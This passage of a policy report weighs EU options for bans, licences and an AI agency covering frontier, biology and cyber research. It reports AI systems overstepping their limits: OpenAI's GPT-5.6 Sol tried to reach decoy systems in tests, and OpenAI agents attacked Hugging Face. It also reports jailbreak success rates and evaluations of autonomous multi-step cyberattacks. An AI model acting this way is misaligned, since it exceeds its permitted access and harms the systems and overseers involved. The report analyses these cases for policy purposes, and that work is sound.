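Governments could also interview researchers and reward whistleblowers. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so most illegal projects would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Governments could copy the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A right to inspect suspicious sites would help only if governments used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention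 lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

Small experiments are much harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two leading models. He knows of no mechanism that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need a larger and more visible test. Inspectors also cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model's failure on a test is hard to interpret.

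Scher considers secret data centres the biggest problem, and automated AI research would make it worse. Human researchers on an illegal project might report it, but if AI systems can do the research, the project may need little more than computers. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. He is also unsure how well countries could verify such an agreement, and several of the verification mechanisms still need years of development.

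### Arguments against a ban

Critics can fairly say that superintelligence is a vague target for a law. In September 2026, President Trump told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams, so the term may now cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. Supporters can avoid the word by writing the law in terms of training runs, tested capabilities and what a system may do without approval. But those measures only approximate the danger, so the law will stop some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one made by an unexpected method.

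A ban could also delay enormous benefits. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 5 million deaths a year, and an agreement delays it by ten years. Then 50 million people would die whom superintelligence would have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year, the threshold would be about 3.8 points. The figures for deaths prevented and length of delay are invented, and the calculation ignores future generations. Including them would favour delay.

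A 10 per cent chance of extinction would therefore justify a ten-year delay in either example if the delay halved that chance. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. They may be right, but the case for delay doesn't depend on that idea. The more doubtful assumption is that delay would reduce the risk. It would only do that if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligent systems, and a broad ban on AI research could make that harder.

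If cautious countries stop, their rivals might continue. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It estimated that a deal between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years without global enforcement. Supporters of a halt reply that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the result. That is a strong argument for an agreement, but a government that suspects the other side of cheating will find little reassurance in it.

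A deal could also break down later, when the world has far more chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the AI Futures Project would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed then, developers would have about 10,000 times the computing power, and self-improvement could go much faster than it would have without the deal. MIRI's draft reduces this danger by letting its council limit the production of AI chips, though this means giving up more of the chips' ordinary uses.

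Finally, enforcement would concentrate power. MIRI's draft would let governments monitor researchers' jobs and place foreign auditors in companies, and give two governments great influence over what the rest of the world may study. Scher acknowledges that governments could use verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give a handful of people at one company unmatched power. Both dangers can be real, so an agreement would need courts, published rules and strict limits on what inspectors may do with what they learn.

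The effect on ordinary computer owners would probably be small at first. The draft treaty requires monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But the limit might have to fall if training became more efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the AI Futures Project would consider capping the sale of consumer hardware, or redesigning its chips so they cannot train AI, if production were heading for about twice the current level.

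### Europe's position

A government can support the global agreement on AI safety that EU ministers called for in December 2026 without supporting a ban on any research. A ban only in Europe would achieve little, because most of the work would continue elsewhere. But Europe has unusual influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands already blocks their export to China. MIRI's draft would make these machines one of the main things to monitor. It would also allow countries with "specific leverage over AI development" to join the governing council, which gives the EU a good argument for a seat.

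### Verdicts

| Test | Building superintelligence | Self-improvement without human approval | More efficient training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law define the forbidden act? | Only through substitutes such as computing power and test results | Yes, if limited to the most capable general-purpose models | Poorly: the same method helps harmless models |
| How much benefit would a ban lose? | Possibly a great deal, but nobody knows | Little: a person has to approve each step | A great deal |
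| Can inspectors detect a breach? | Partly: large training runs are visible, secret projects less so | Mostly at known companies, through records and resident inspectors | Rarely, until someone uses the method on a large scale |
| Will the work move elsewhere? | Yes, without the United States and China | Some of it, though the rule would cost companies little | Yes |
| Would a weaker measure be enough? | Not known: nobody can yet show that such a system is safe | No: without approval, people may not notice a problem in time | Yes: report large gains to the regulator |
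| Verdict | International moratorium, with licences for frontier training until then | Ban | No ban |

The ban on unapproved self-improvement should forbid developers from letting a frontier model train or modify a more capable successor unless a named person has approved the run. It should apply only to frontier models because many ordinary programs, such as spam filters, retrain themselves every day. It also has to cover models that a company uses only internally, where existing EU law is least clear. The main weakness is that approval can become a formality. To prevent this, the approver would need enough time, an account of what the model is about to change, and the authority to refuse. Inspectors should also check a sample of the decisions.

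The EU should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence itself, to end when independent scientists can show that people could control such a system. The moratorium should restrict large training runs first and add only those research methods that inspectors can realistically check. MIRI would object that better methods will eventually defeat any limit on computing power. That is probably true, so the limit would have to fall as methods improved, and the agreement might also need to restrict some of those methods.

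Until there is an agreement, the EU can require a licence for the largest training runs and for using frontier models to do AI research. The strongest objection from supporters of a ban is that nobody knows what conditions would make superintelligence safe, so a licensing authority could not set them. The authority should therefore refuse any project whose risks it cannot assess. The licence requirement would then come close to banning the most extreme projects, without affecting most AI research.

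The licence should also contain a trigger for a pause. Independent evaluators could measure the share of a company's research that AI systems do without help and how quickly each new model improves on the last. If both figures passed limits set in advance, training would stop until the authority had reviewed it. The company could not rely on its own model's ratings, as Anthropic did for its 26 per cent figure. A European trigger would not stop an American company from training in the United States, but governments could negotiate over the evaluators' measurements, which would be more definite than the term "superintelligence".

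## Judging AI research for biology and cyber operations

In biology and cyber operations, an AI model can be dangerous even when it obeys its user, whereas people who want to ban superintelligence fear a system that nobody can control. Much of the research is dual-use, and regulators can rarely tell protective work from harmful work by its methods, so most proposed rules control who may use the results.

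### What AI adds in biology

Chatbots and biological design models create different risks. A general chatbot can explain laboratory methods to a beginner, which might increase the number of people able to start an outbreak. A design model learns from genetic or protein sequences and proposes new ones. A beginner could do little with these new sequences, but an expert might use them to create a pathogen worse than any in nature.

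The best evidence on chatbots is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. About half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbot access (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

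The number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the groups, but the trial does not show that chatbots were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the chatbot group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with chatbots. Fewer people succeeded than planned, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

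Chatbot users did get further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, their estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But an attacker might have training, helpers or a newer model, and the trial did not test whether chatbots help experts.

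Written tests give more alarming results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, among other sources, as evidence that models do well on written biology tests, but warn that the scores may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. Earlier public trials of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants. No published trial of similar size seems to have tested the models of 2026, so claims about how much those models help beginners rely largely on written tests, many of them run by the developers.

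Developers have added safeguards without waiting for better evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters and security because it could not rule out that the model would help beginners make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

The results of the trial also can't be used to judge biological design models. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had designed working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. To make misuse harder, the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the original training data.

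### What AI can do in cyber operations

The evidence on hacking is stronger, partly because testers can run a whole attack on computers set up for testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, tested in April 2026, showed a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

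*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The first success against the industrial system is better evidence of progress. Performance on the 32-step attack was still improving when the models reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. But success in a simulation doesn't show how a model would fare against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

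OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with stronger protections. So OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model even at the Critical level.

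The safeguards are imperfect. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, so OpenAI also needs to watch for repeated attempts and suspend the accounts behind them.

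### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can repair it before attackers use it. Suppose a program with a serious flaw runs on 10,000 hospital systems, and each month hospitals install the repair on half of the systems that still need it. All 10,000 systems are exposed if attackers find the flaw on the day the repair comes out, compared with 1,250 if they find it three months later.

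This is the argument for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of defensive partners through Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). OpenAI released Astra widely but planned to give the model's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to members of its defensive programme, Daybreak Blue.

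The head start may be short, because one company can't control what its rivals release. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also reached the last stage of the 32-step attack in its best attempt. Some hospital equipment is too old to update, however long the head start lasts.

Staged release is less useful in biology than in cyber operations. Vaccine researchers could benefit from early access to a design model, but they can't prepare vaccines against every pathogen someone might design. Defenders do have one advantage in biology, because an attacker has to turn a design into physical material.

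### Where a rule can act

| Point of control | Biology | Cyber operations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out data on dangerous viruses | Hardly possible, since ordinary code teaches much the same skills | Others can train a published model on the missing data |
| Access to the model | Check who the users are and block dangerous requests | The same | Fails if the model file leaks, and blocks some honest users |
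| Publication | Withhold the model file or the most dangerous designs | Withhold details of a flaw until a repair is ready | Others may make the same discovery |
| DNA orders | Check the sequence and the customer | No equivalent | Buyers may turn to suppliers that do not check |
| Staged release | Gives vaccine researchers a little more time | Gives engineers time to make repairs | Ends when a rival releases a similar model |

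Screening DNA orders is the most promising of these in biology, because it works whether an attacker used a chatbot, a design model or a textbook. Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which check the sequence and the customer. No law requires these checks across the EU and its closest neighbours, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). Suppliers that check carefully may lose customers to cheaper or faster rivals.

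RAND estimates that voluntary screening would bring average net benefits of €193 million a year over ten years. Linking screening to EU research funding would raise the figure to about €1.1 billion, and making screening compulsory would raise it to about €4.6 billion. The compulsory scheme does best because it leaves careless or malicious buyers few suppliers in the EU that do not screen.

RAND also estimates that compulsory screening would avoid losses of €6 for every €1 it costs. Together with the net benefit, this implies a cost of about €0.9 billion a year. The scheme would cost more than it saved if the avoided losses were less than a sixth of the estimate, which is a real possibility because they depend on the probability of very rare events. The cost could also be lower than estimated, because RAND assumed that checking a customer after a flagged order would cost €100, and some companies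 say they can do it for $20. The charity Sentinel Bio helped to fund both this analysis and the chatbot trial.

AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Updated software caught most of them. A law should therefore require suppliers to keep their software up to date.

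### What EU and US rules require

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. According to its preamble, suppliers would have to confirm that a customer has a legitimate need and peaceful purposes before providing a listed product. The list would cover certain DNA sequences and the desktop machines that can make them, and each machine would have to screen for those sequences automatically. Suppliers would have to report suspicious orders, and nobody could provide listed products to the general public. Universities would have the same screening duties as companies, except when colleagues in one institution share material.

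The proposal also addresses a gap in the AI Act, whose duties on systemic risk don't cover specialised models. A new group of independent scientists would monitor AI models used in biology and alert the Commission if one posed a systemic biological risk. The preamble gives the group no power to stop such a model, so the Commission would need other powers to act on an alert.

Progress has been slow. In June 2026, EU health ministers adopted a position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Council of the European Union's background note for that debate, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), lists biosecurity among the law's aims, but its two questions for ministers were about their general priorities and how to improve competitiveness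 and access to new products.

The regulation was still under discussion in October, when OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that Austria's provinces objected to giving the Commission ever more powers. One such power would let the Commission update the list of controlled products. Without it, the EU would have to pass new legislation each time scientists identified another danger.

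US federal policy on DNA orders has relied on funding conditions. A 2024 framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but the executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. The July 2026 pathogen policy mostly exempts AI design work. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. The law does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

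### Verdicts

| Test | Biological design models | Models built to make pathogens more dangerous | AI that finds and exploits software flaws | AI attack programs that spread by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law define the forbidden act? | No: the same model can serve medicine | Yes, by what the developer trains and tests the model to do | No: defenders need the same skill | Yes: running one outside an isolated network |
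| How much benefit would a ban lose? | A great deal | Little, with an exemption for some vaccine research | A great deal | Little |
| Can inspectors detect a breach? | Partly, through published models and large training runs | Partly, through staff reports and DNA orders | Partly, at large developers | Often only once it has spread |
| Will the work move elsewhere? | Yes | Some of it, though few legitimate laboratories want it | Yes | Criminals abroad will ignore the ban |
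| Would a weaker measure be enough? | Usually: access checks and DNA screening | No | Usually: monitoring and staged release | No |
| Verdict | Licence for the most capable models | Ban, with licensed exemptions | Licence for the most capable models, with staged release | Ban |

Bans on whole fields fail the first two tests, which is why most proposals involve licences and limits on access. A licence can let a hospital use a model that anonymous customers cannot. It would also be more stable than a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite at any time.

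The licence should apply before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing such models inside the company is risky. In OpenAI's tests without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems 56 per cent of the time, according to The National CIO Review, while Astra stayed within its task. These are the company's own results, and an authority would need independent ones before granting a licence.

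The biological ban should cover training or adapting a model to make a pathogen spread more easily, cause more severe disease or resist treatment. It should also cover connecting a model to laboratory equipment that makes dangerous pathogens without a person approving each step. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing biological weapons, but its prohibition depends on purpose, so it may not cover a reckless scientist who has no hostile intent. Someone could still evade the ban by privately adapting a published model on a few computers, and DNA screening would then be the main chance to stop them.

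EU law already makes it a crime to produce or sell programs designed mainly for cyberattacks with the intent that they be used for a crime. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule based on intent would probably not have covered that incident. The new ban should therefore apply to anyone who knowingly runs a self-spreading attack program outside an isolated network, whatever their purpose. Licence conditions on isolation and monitoring are a better way to handle accidental escapes, because a ban can't prevent an event nobody planned.

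### Lost medical and security research

Critics fear that even narrow controls would stop useful work. A design model trained without data on human viruses may be worse at designing vaccines against those viruses. RAND's calculation includes the value of legitimate research that screening would delay, change, prevent or drive abroad, but does not fully count the long-term effect on innovation. RAND thinks much more research than expected would have to shrink or leave the EU before the costs exceeded the benefits, because DNA is a small part of most research budgets.

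Security researchers have more reason to worry, since they need to attack systems to test them. In 2013 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict trade in software for breaking into computers. Researchers objected that the wording could stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws, and governments added exemptions for such warnings in 2017.

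Access limits on AI already create similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and block it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. Staged release can also favour large companies over the volunteers who maintain free software that hospitals and utilities use. A licence should therefore require developers to give qualified defenders of any size access, decide on their applications within days and let them appeal to someone outside the company.

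## Deciding whether Europe needs a new agency and what powers it may hold

Licensing frontier training, banning a few kinds of research and inspecting for compliance all require an authority. National regulators could do some of this work, but a company refused a licence in one country could apply in another, and few countries could hire enough specialists. The EU has been debating a single European body since 2017. The body's powers would depend as much on EU law as on politics.

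### Parliament's request in 2017

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017) asked the European Commission to consider designating a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The agency would give EU and national authorities technical, ethical and regulatory advice. Its staff of regulators and outside experts would monitor how different industries used robots, identify good practice and, where appropriate, recommend new rules. Parliament wanted the agency to have "a proper budget" but did not suggest a figure. It also asked the Commission to look into whether the agency should run a register of advanced robots.

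None of these tasks would have let the agency stop a project. Parliament wrote that its rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". The model "licences" it proposed for designers and users of robots were ethical guidelines, not permits that an authority could refuse. Its definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical part, so the register would have excluded software-only AI models.

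The European Parliament's 2017 resolution mentions the possibility that AI could one day surpass human intellectual capacity, and asks for more research into long-term risks. But it gives the agency it requests no role in controlling those risks, so people who cite it as support for a body that could ban research are overstating what Parliament asked for.

Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one in the vote, but accounts differ on the count. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

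The agency was more contentious than it appears from those totals. According to the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the liberal group asked for separate votes on both paragraphs describing the agency. The liberals and a far-right group also asked for one on whether the agency might run the register. All three passages stayed in the final text.

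### The consultation and the Commission's reply

*Have your say on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence!* (Evas, 2017) announced a public consultation that Parliament had opened nine days before the vote. The consultation asked whether the EU should create a new agency, use an existing one or do neither. A copy completed by the digital-rights network EDRi (2017) shows that industry, consumer groups, academics and public authorities had their own questionnaire, with six sections on the policies in Parliament's draft report.

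According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, 96 per cent of respondents in the preliminary results thought international regulation of AI and robotics was desirable. Their main reasons for wanting EU rules were data protection, values, liability and competitiveness. The areas they considered urgent included self-driving cars, drones and care robots. This is weak evidence of support for a new agency, because people can want rules but expect existing authorities to enforce them. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of the public.

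Supporters of an agency could point to cross-border products and to the shortage of expertise in national ministries. The best argument against it follows from EUnited Robotics' complaint that Parliament had lumped very different products together. Most of these products already had a regulator that understood them, so an agency for all robots would have had to duplicate that knowledge or take staff from the existing regulators.

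The Commission could refuse Parliament's request, but EU Reporter notes that it had to give reasons if it did. According to the National Law Review, the Commission replied on 16 May 2017 with plans to review product liability and safety rules, develop certification and insurance for self-driving cars, and fund research. EUobserver reports that the Commission rejected the proposed agency.

EUobserver adds that French president Emmanuel Macron proposed "exactly such an agency" a few months later. That is misleading, because the agency he proposed in his Sorbonne speech that September was meant to fund breakthrough innovation, including in AI. Funding research is very different from restricting it, and the same body should probably not do both.

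### From an agency to an office

In 2018, AI4People, a group of academics and policy experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, revived the idea of a regulator. Its ethical framework for AI recommended an EU oversight agency that would scientifically evaluate and supervise AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs. The group also wanted products monitored after release. The proposal was stronger than Parliament's but still limited to products.

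The European Parliament returned to the subject in a resolution on AI, robotics and related technologies (European Parliament, 2020). An early draft called for a European agency for AI, but the version members adopted in October relied on a supervisory authority in each member state and left coordination to the Commission or whichever EU body legislators might choose.

Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, tried to make the choice more systematic in *Foundations for the future* (2021). She argued that the designers of an AI institution have to settle its purpose, the territory it covers, and the people and equipment it needs. She described four purposes that could each be the basis of a European AI agency: coordinating other bodies, analysing developments, developing policies and standards, and investigating whether people comply.

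Stix's distinction explains much of the confusion in the debate. Parliament's 2017 agency would mainly have coordinated and analysed, whereas a body that enforces a research ban has to investigate. An analyst needs companies to talk openly, and they may stop if the analyst can also punish them. Aviation deals with this by having one body investigate accidents and another enforce the rules.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act provided for a board of national representatives but no agency. In 2023 Parliament proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, which would have made it close to an agency. The Commission instead set up the AI Office inside its own technology department in early 2024, and the final Act kept it there. The Office therefore has no legal personality of its own, and its formal decisions are the Commission's.

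### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, in addition to receiving the notifications and reports that the Act requires from them.

1. It can demand documents and other information. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading answers, risks a fine.
2. It can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
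3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

An independent scientific panel can trigger an evaluation by warning the Office about a model. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

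These powers are considerable once a model is on sale. They are much weaker at the research stage, because the Office can restrict a model's availability on the market but has no express power to halt a training run. The Act's chapter on these models also gives the Office no right to enter a company's premises, as the Commission can in competition cases.

### Whether the EU may regulate research at all

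The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and no article gives it a general power to ban dangerous research. It usually bases technology law on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, where goods and services move freely between member states. Parliament named this article in 2017, and most of the AI Act is based on it.

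The market purpose has to be genuine. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising, because banning it on posters and ashtrays did little to help trade between countries. But in 2004 the Court upheld an EU-wide ban under the same article on snus, a tobacco that people place under the lip. Several countries had banned snus or were planning to, and the Court accepted the EU-wide ban as a way to prevent differing national rules.

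A ban on research is less closely tied to the market than a ban on a product. The best precedent is a 2010 directive on animal experiments, also based on Article 114. The EU justified it partly by pointing out that different national rules gave laboratories in some countries an advantage. Under the directive, researchers must get approval for each project before it starts. Each year, inspectors must visit at least a third of the establishments that use animals, and some visits must be unannounced. The directive also bans experiments on great apes, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

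So EU law can require licences and inspections for some research, and even ban some, including research at universities. But national authorities grant the approvals and carry out the inspections under this directive, so it supports the case for EU rules more than the case for an EU inspectorate.

A rule on training frontier AI models would fit Article 114 well. If France required a licence for large training runs and Ireland did not, companies could move their training to Ireland and still sell the models in France. A single EU rule could prevent this. Once the rule is justified on market grounds, the article also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health and safety protection. A ban on publishing a mathematical idea about self-improvement would be much harder to justify, because the link to trade is weak and the Charter protects academic freedom.

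If Article 114 were not enough, the EU could use Article 352, which covers cases where the treaties set a goal but do not provide the necessary power. Using it requires every government to agree, so a single country could block the law.

### How much an agency may decide

Once legislators have a legal basis for a rule, they must decide who applies it. The main limit on the powers they can give an agency comes from a 1958 case, in which the Court ruled that the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, could delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court could review, but not wide discretion to make policy. The case arose after the High Authority let two private-law bodies run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal for steelmakers, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, objected to the levies it had to pay.

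For decades many lawyers read *Meroni* as barring EU agencies from taking any important decision. The Court took a more relaxed view in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). A 2012 regulation allowed ESMA to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price, which can speed up a collapse in prices. Britain argued that the regulation gave ESMA too much discretion and that Article 114 could not support it.

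The Court disagreed on both points. ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult another body, consider specified side effects, and review each ban at least every three months. The Court held that these conditions limited ESMA's discretion enough for judges to check its decisions.

Legislators could write an emergency power over AI training in the same way. An agency might be allowed to suspend a training run if:

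- the model passes a test named in the law, such as completing a listed attack on a power grid without help
- the danger could affect more than one country, and the national authority has not contained it
- the agency has consulted the scientific panel and considered a milder measure
- the order lapses after three months unless the agency renews it with reasons
- the company can go to court at once.

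By contrast, a law would almost certainly fail if it let an agency forbid any research posing an "undue risk" to humanity, as Rosen says Richard Posner wanted for the United States. The agency would be deciding how much risk society should accept. Under *Meroni*, only institutions with political responsibility may make that kind of policy choice.

An aviation regulator can check a wing against hundreds of pages of engineering standards, so it has limited discretion even when it makes a very important decision. Nobody can yet write comparable standards for an AI system that might escape human control, so a regulator would have to rely heavily on judgement in the cases that matter most. An agency has the least legal freedom to use its judgement in those same cases.

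Usually, the agency does the science and the Commission signs the decision. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, works roughly this way, and in 2024 the Court treated the Commission's approval as the step that gave a rescue plan its legal force. But commissioners can refuse to sign for political reasons. *Meroni* is much less of an obstacle for the AI Office, because the office is part of the Commission and the treaties let legislators give the Commission executive powers directly.

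Neither the Commission nor an agency could create a research ban on its own. The EU treaties reserve the essential choices in any field for legislation, so Parliament and the member states' governments would have to decide which research to forbid. The Commission or an agency could then update technical details, such as a compute threshold or a list of DNA sequences.

### National security

The EU treaties leave national security solely to member states and let them protect their essential interests in making and trading arms. An EU agency could not demand to see the software of a French missile or a German intelligence service's hacking tools.

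But governments cannot exempt a project from EU law just by calling it a security matter. In 2020 the Court ruled that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telephone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for security purposes, because the rules governed what private companies did. A company that trains a commercial model and also sells it to an army would probably remain under an AI regulator for its commercial work, but a laboratory that works only for a defence ministry probably would not.

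Aviation law offers a partial way round this. Military aircraft are outside the EU's safety rules, but a country may choose to apply them to some of its military or police flying. An AI law could give governments the same choice for research they consider safe to show to inspectors, though the least cautious government would be the least likely to accept.

### What existing European bodies can do

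People who want an AI regulator often name an existing agency as the model, but those bodies have very different powers.

| Body | What it decides | What others decide | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Whether to recommend a medicine for approval | The Commission approves or refuses it; national authorities approve clinical trials | National inspectors, whom the agency coordinates |
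| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Whether an aircraft design is safe enough for a certificate, and when to suspend one | National authorities license most airlines and pilots; the Commission imposes fines | The agency's own staff and national inspectors |
| European Chemicals Agency | Whether companies have supplied enough safety data, and which further tests they must do | The Commission, with member states, restricts or authorises dangerous chemicals | National inspectors |
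| Euratom inspectors | Whether civil nuclear material is where its owner says it is | The Commission imposes sanctions, and a court can order access | The inspectors themselves, who work for the Commission |

The European Medicines Agency, which AI4People took as its example, gives the Commission an opinion on whether to license a drug. The Commission makes the decision, but nearly always follows the opinion. The agency would also be a poor model for research, because national authorities decide whether a company may test a new drug on people.

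EASA is closer to the kind of agency that supporters of licensing want. On 12 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, it suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights in Europe, a day before the American regulator did the same. It also has powers over products before they go on sale. A manufacturer needs a permit to fly an uncertified prototype, and EASA approves the safety conditions for those flights. A licence to test an AI agent on an isolated network could work in much the same way.

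The European Chemicals Agency shows how a regulator can make companies produce evidence. A company that fails to register a substance with the required data may not sell it in the EU. But REACH, the law the agency applies, has exemptions for research, so copying it would leave the same gap in research oversight as the AI Act.

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, has the furthest-reaching powers over research. Its inspectors may enter any site that holds civil nuclear material, including research reactors, at any time, and may see the records and question the staff. If an operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to order it, or in urgent cases order it itself. The Commission can punish a serious breach by putting the company under outside management for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material.

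Euratom can do this because it tracks a material rather than a product or a purpose. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and inspectors could count them in large data centres. But unlike a count of uranium, a count of chips becomes a less reliable guide as training methods improve. Euratom also has no access to material that governments have assigned to defence. Its powers come from its own treaty, which all the member states ratified, so the EU cannot give a new agency the same powers simply by citing Euratom as a precedent.

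### Four designs

The EU could strengthen the AI Office, create an agency that only advises, create one that grants licences, or set up a new body by treaty. The table shows the widest powers over research that legislators or governments could probably lawfully give each body.

| Design | Could it ban research? | Could it license research? | Could it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI Office | It could enforce bans set in legislation and order temporary stops | Yes, after a change to the AI Act | Yes, with new powers to enter premises |
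| Advisory agency | No | No, but it could assess applications for others | Only with consent, or alongside another authority |
| Licensing agency | It could enforce bans set in legislation and order stops on precise conditions | Yes, where the criteria are precise; otherwise the Commission would have to sign | Yes |
| Treaty body | Yes, as far as the treaty allows | Yes | Yes, including military sites if governments agree |

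An advisory agency would be the easiest to create and is roughly what Parliament wanted in 2017. It would add little now, because the AI Office and its scientific panel already do much of that work. The best argument for it is that companies might be more open with a body that cannot punish them, but a confidential reporting system for near misses could encourage the same openness without a new agency.

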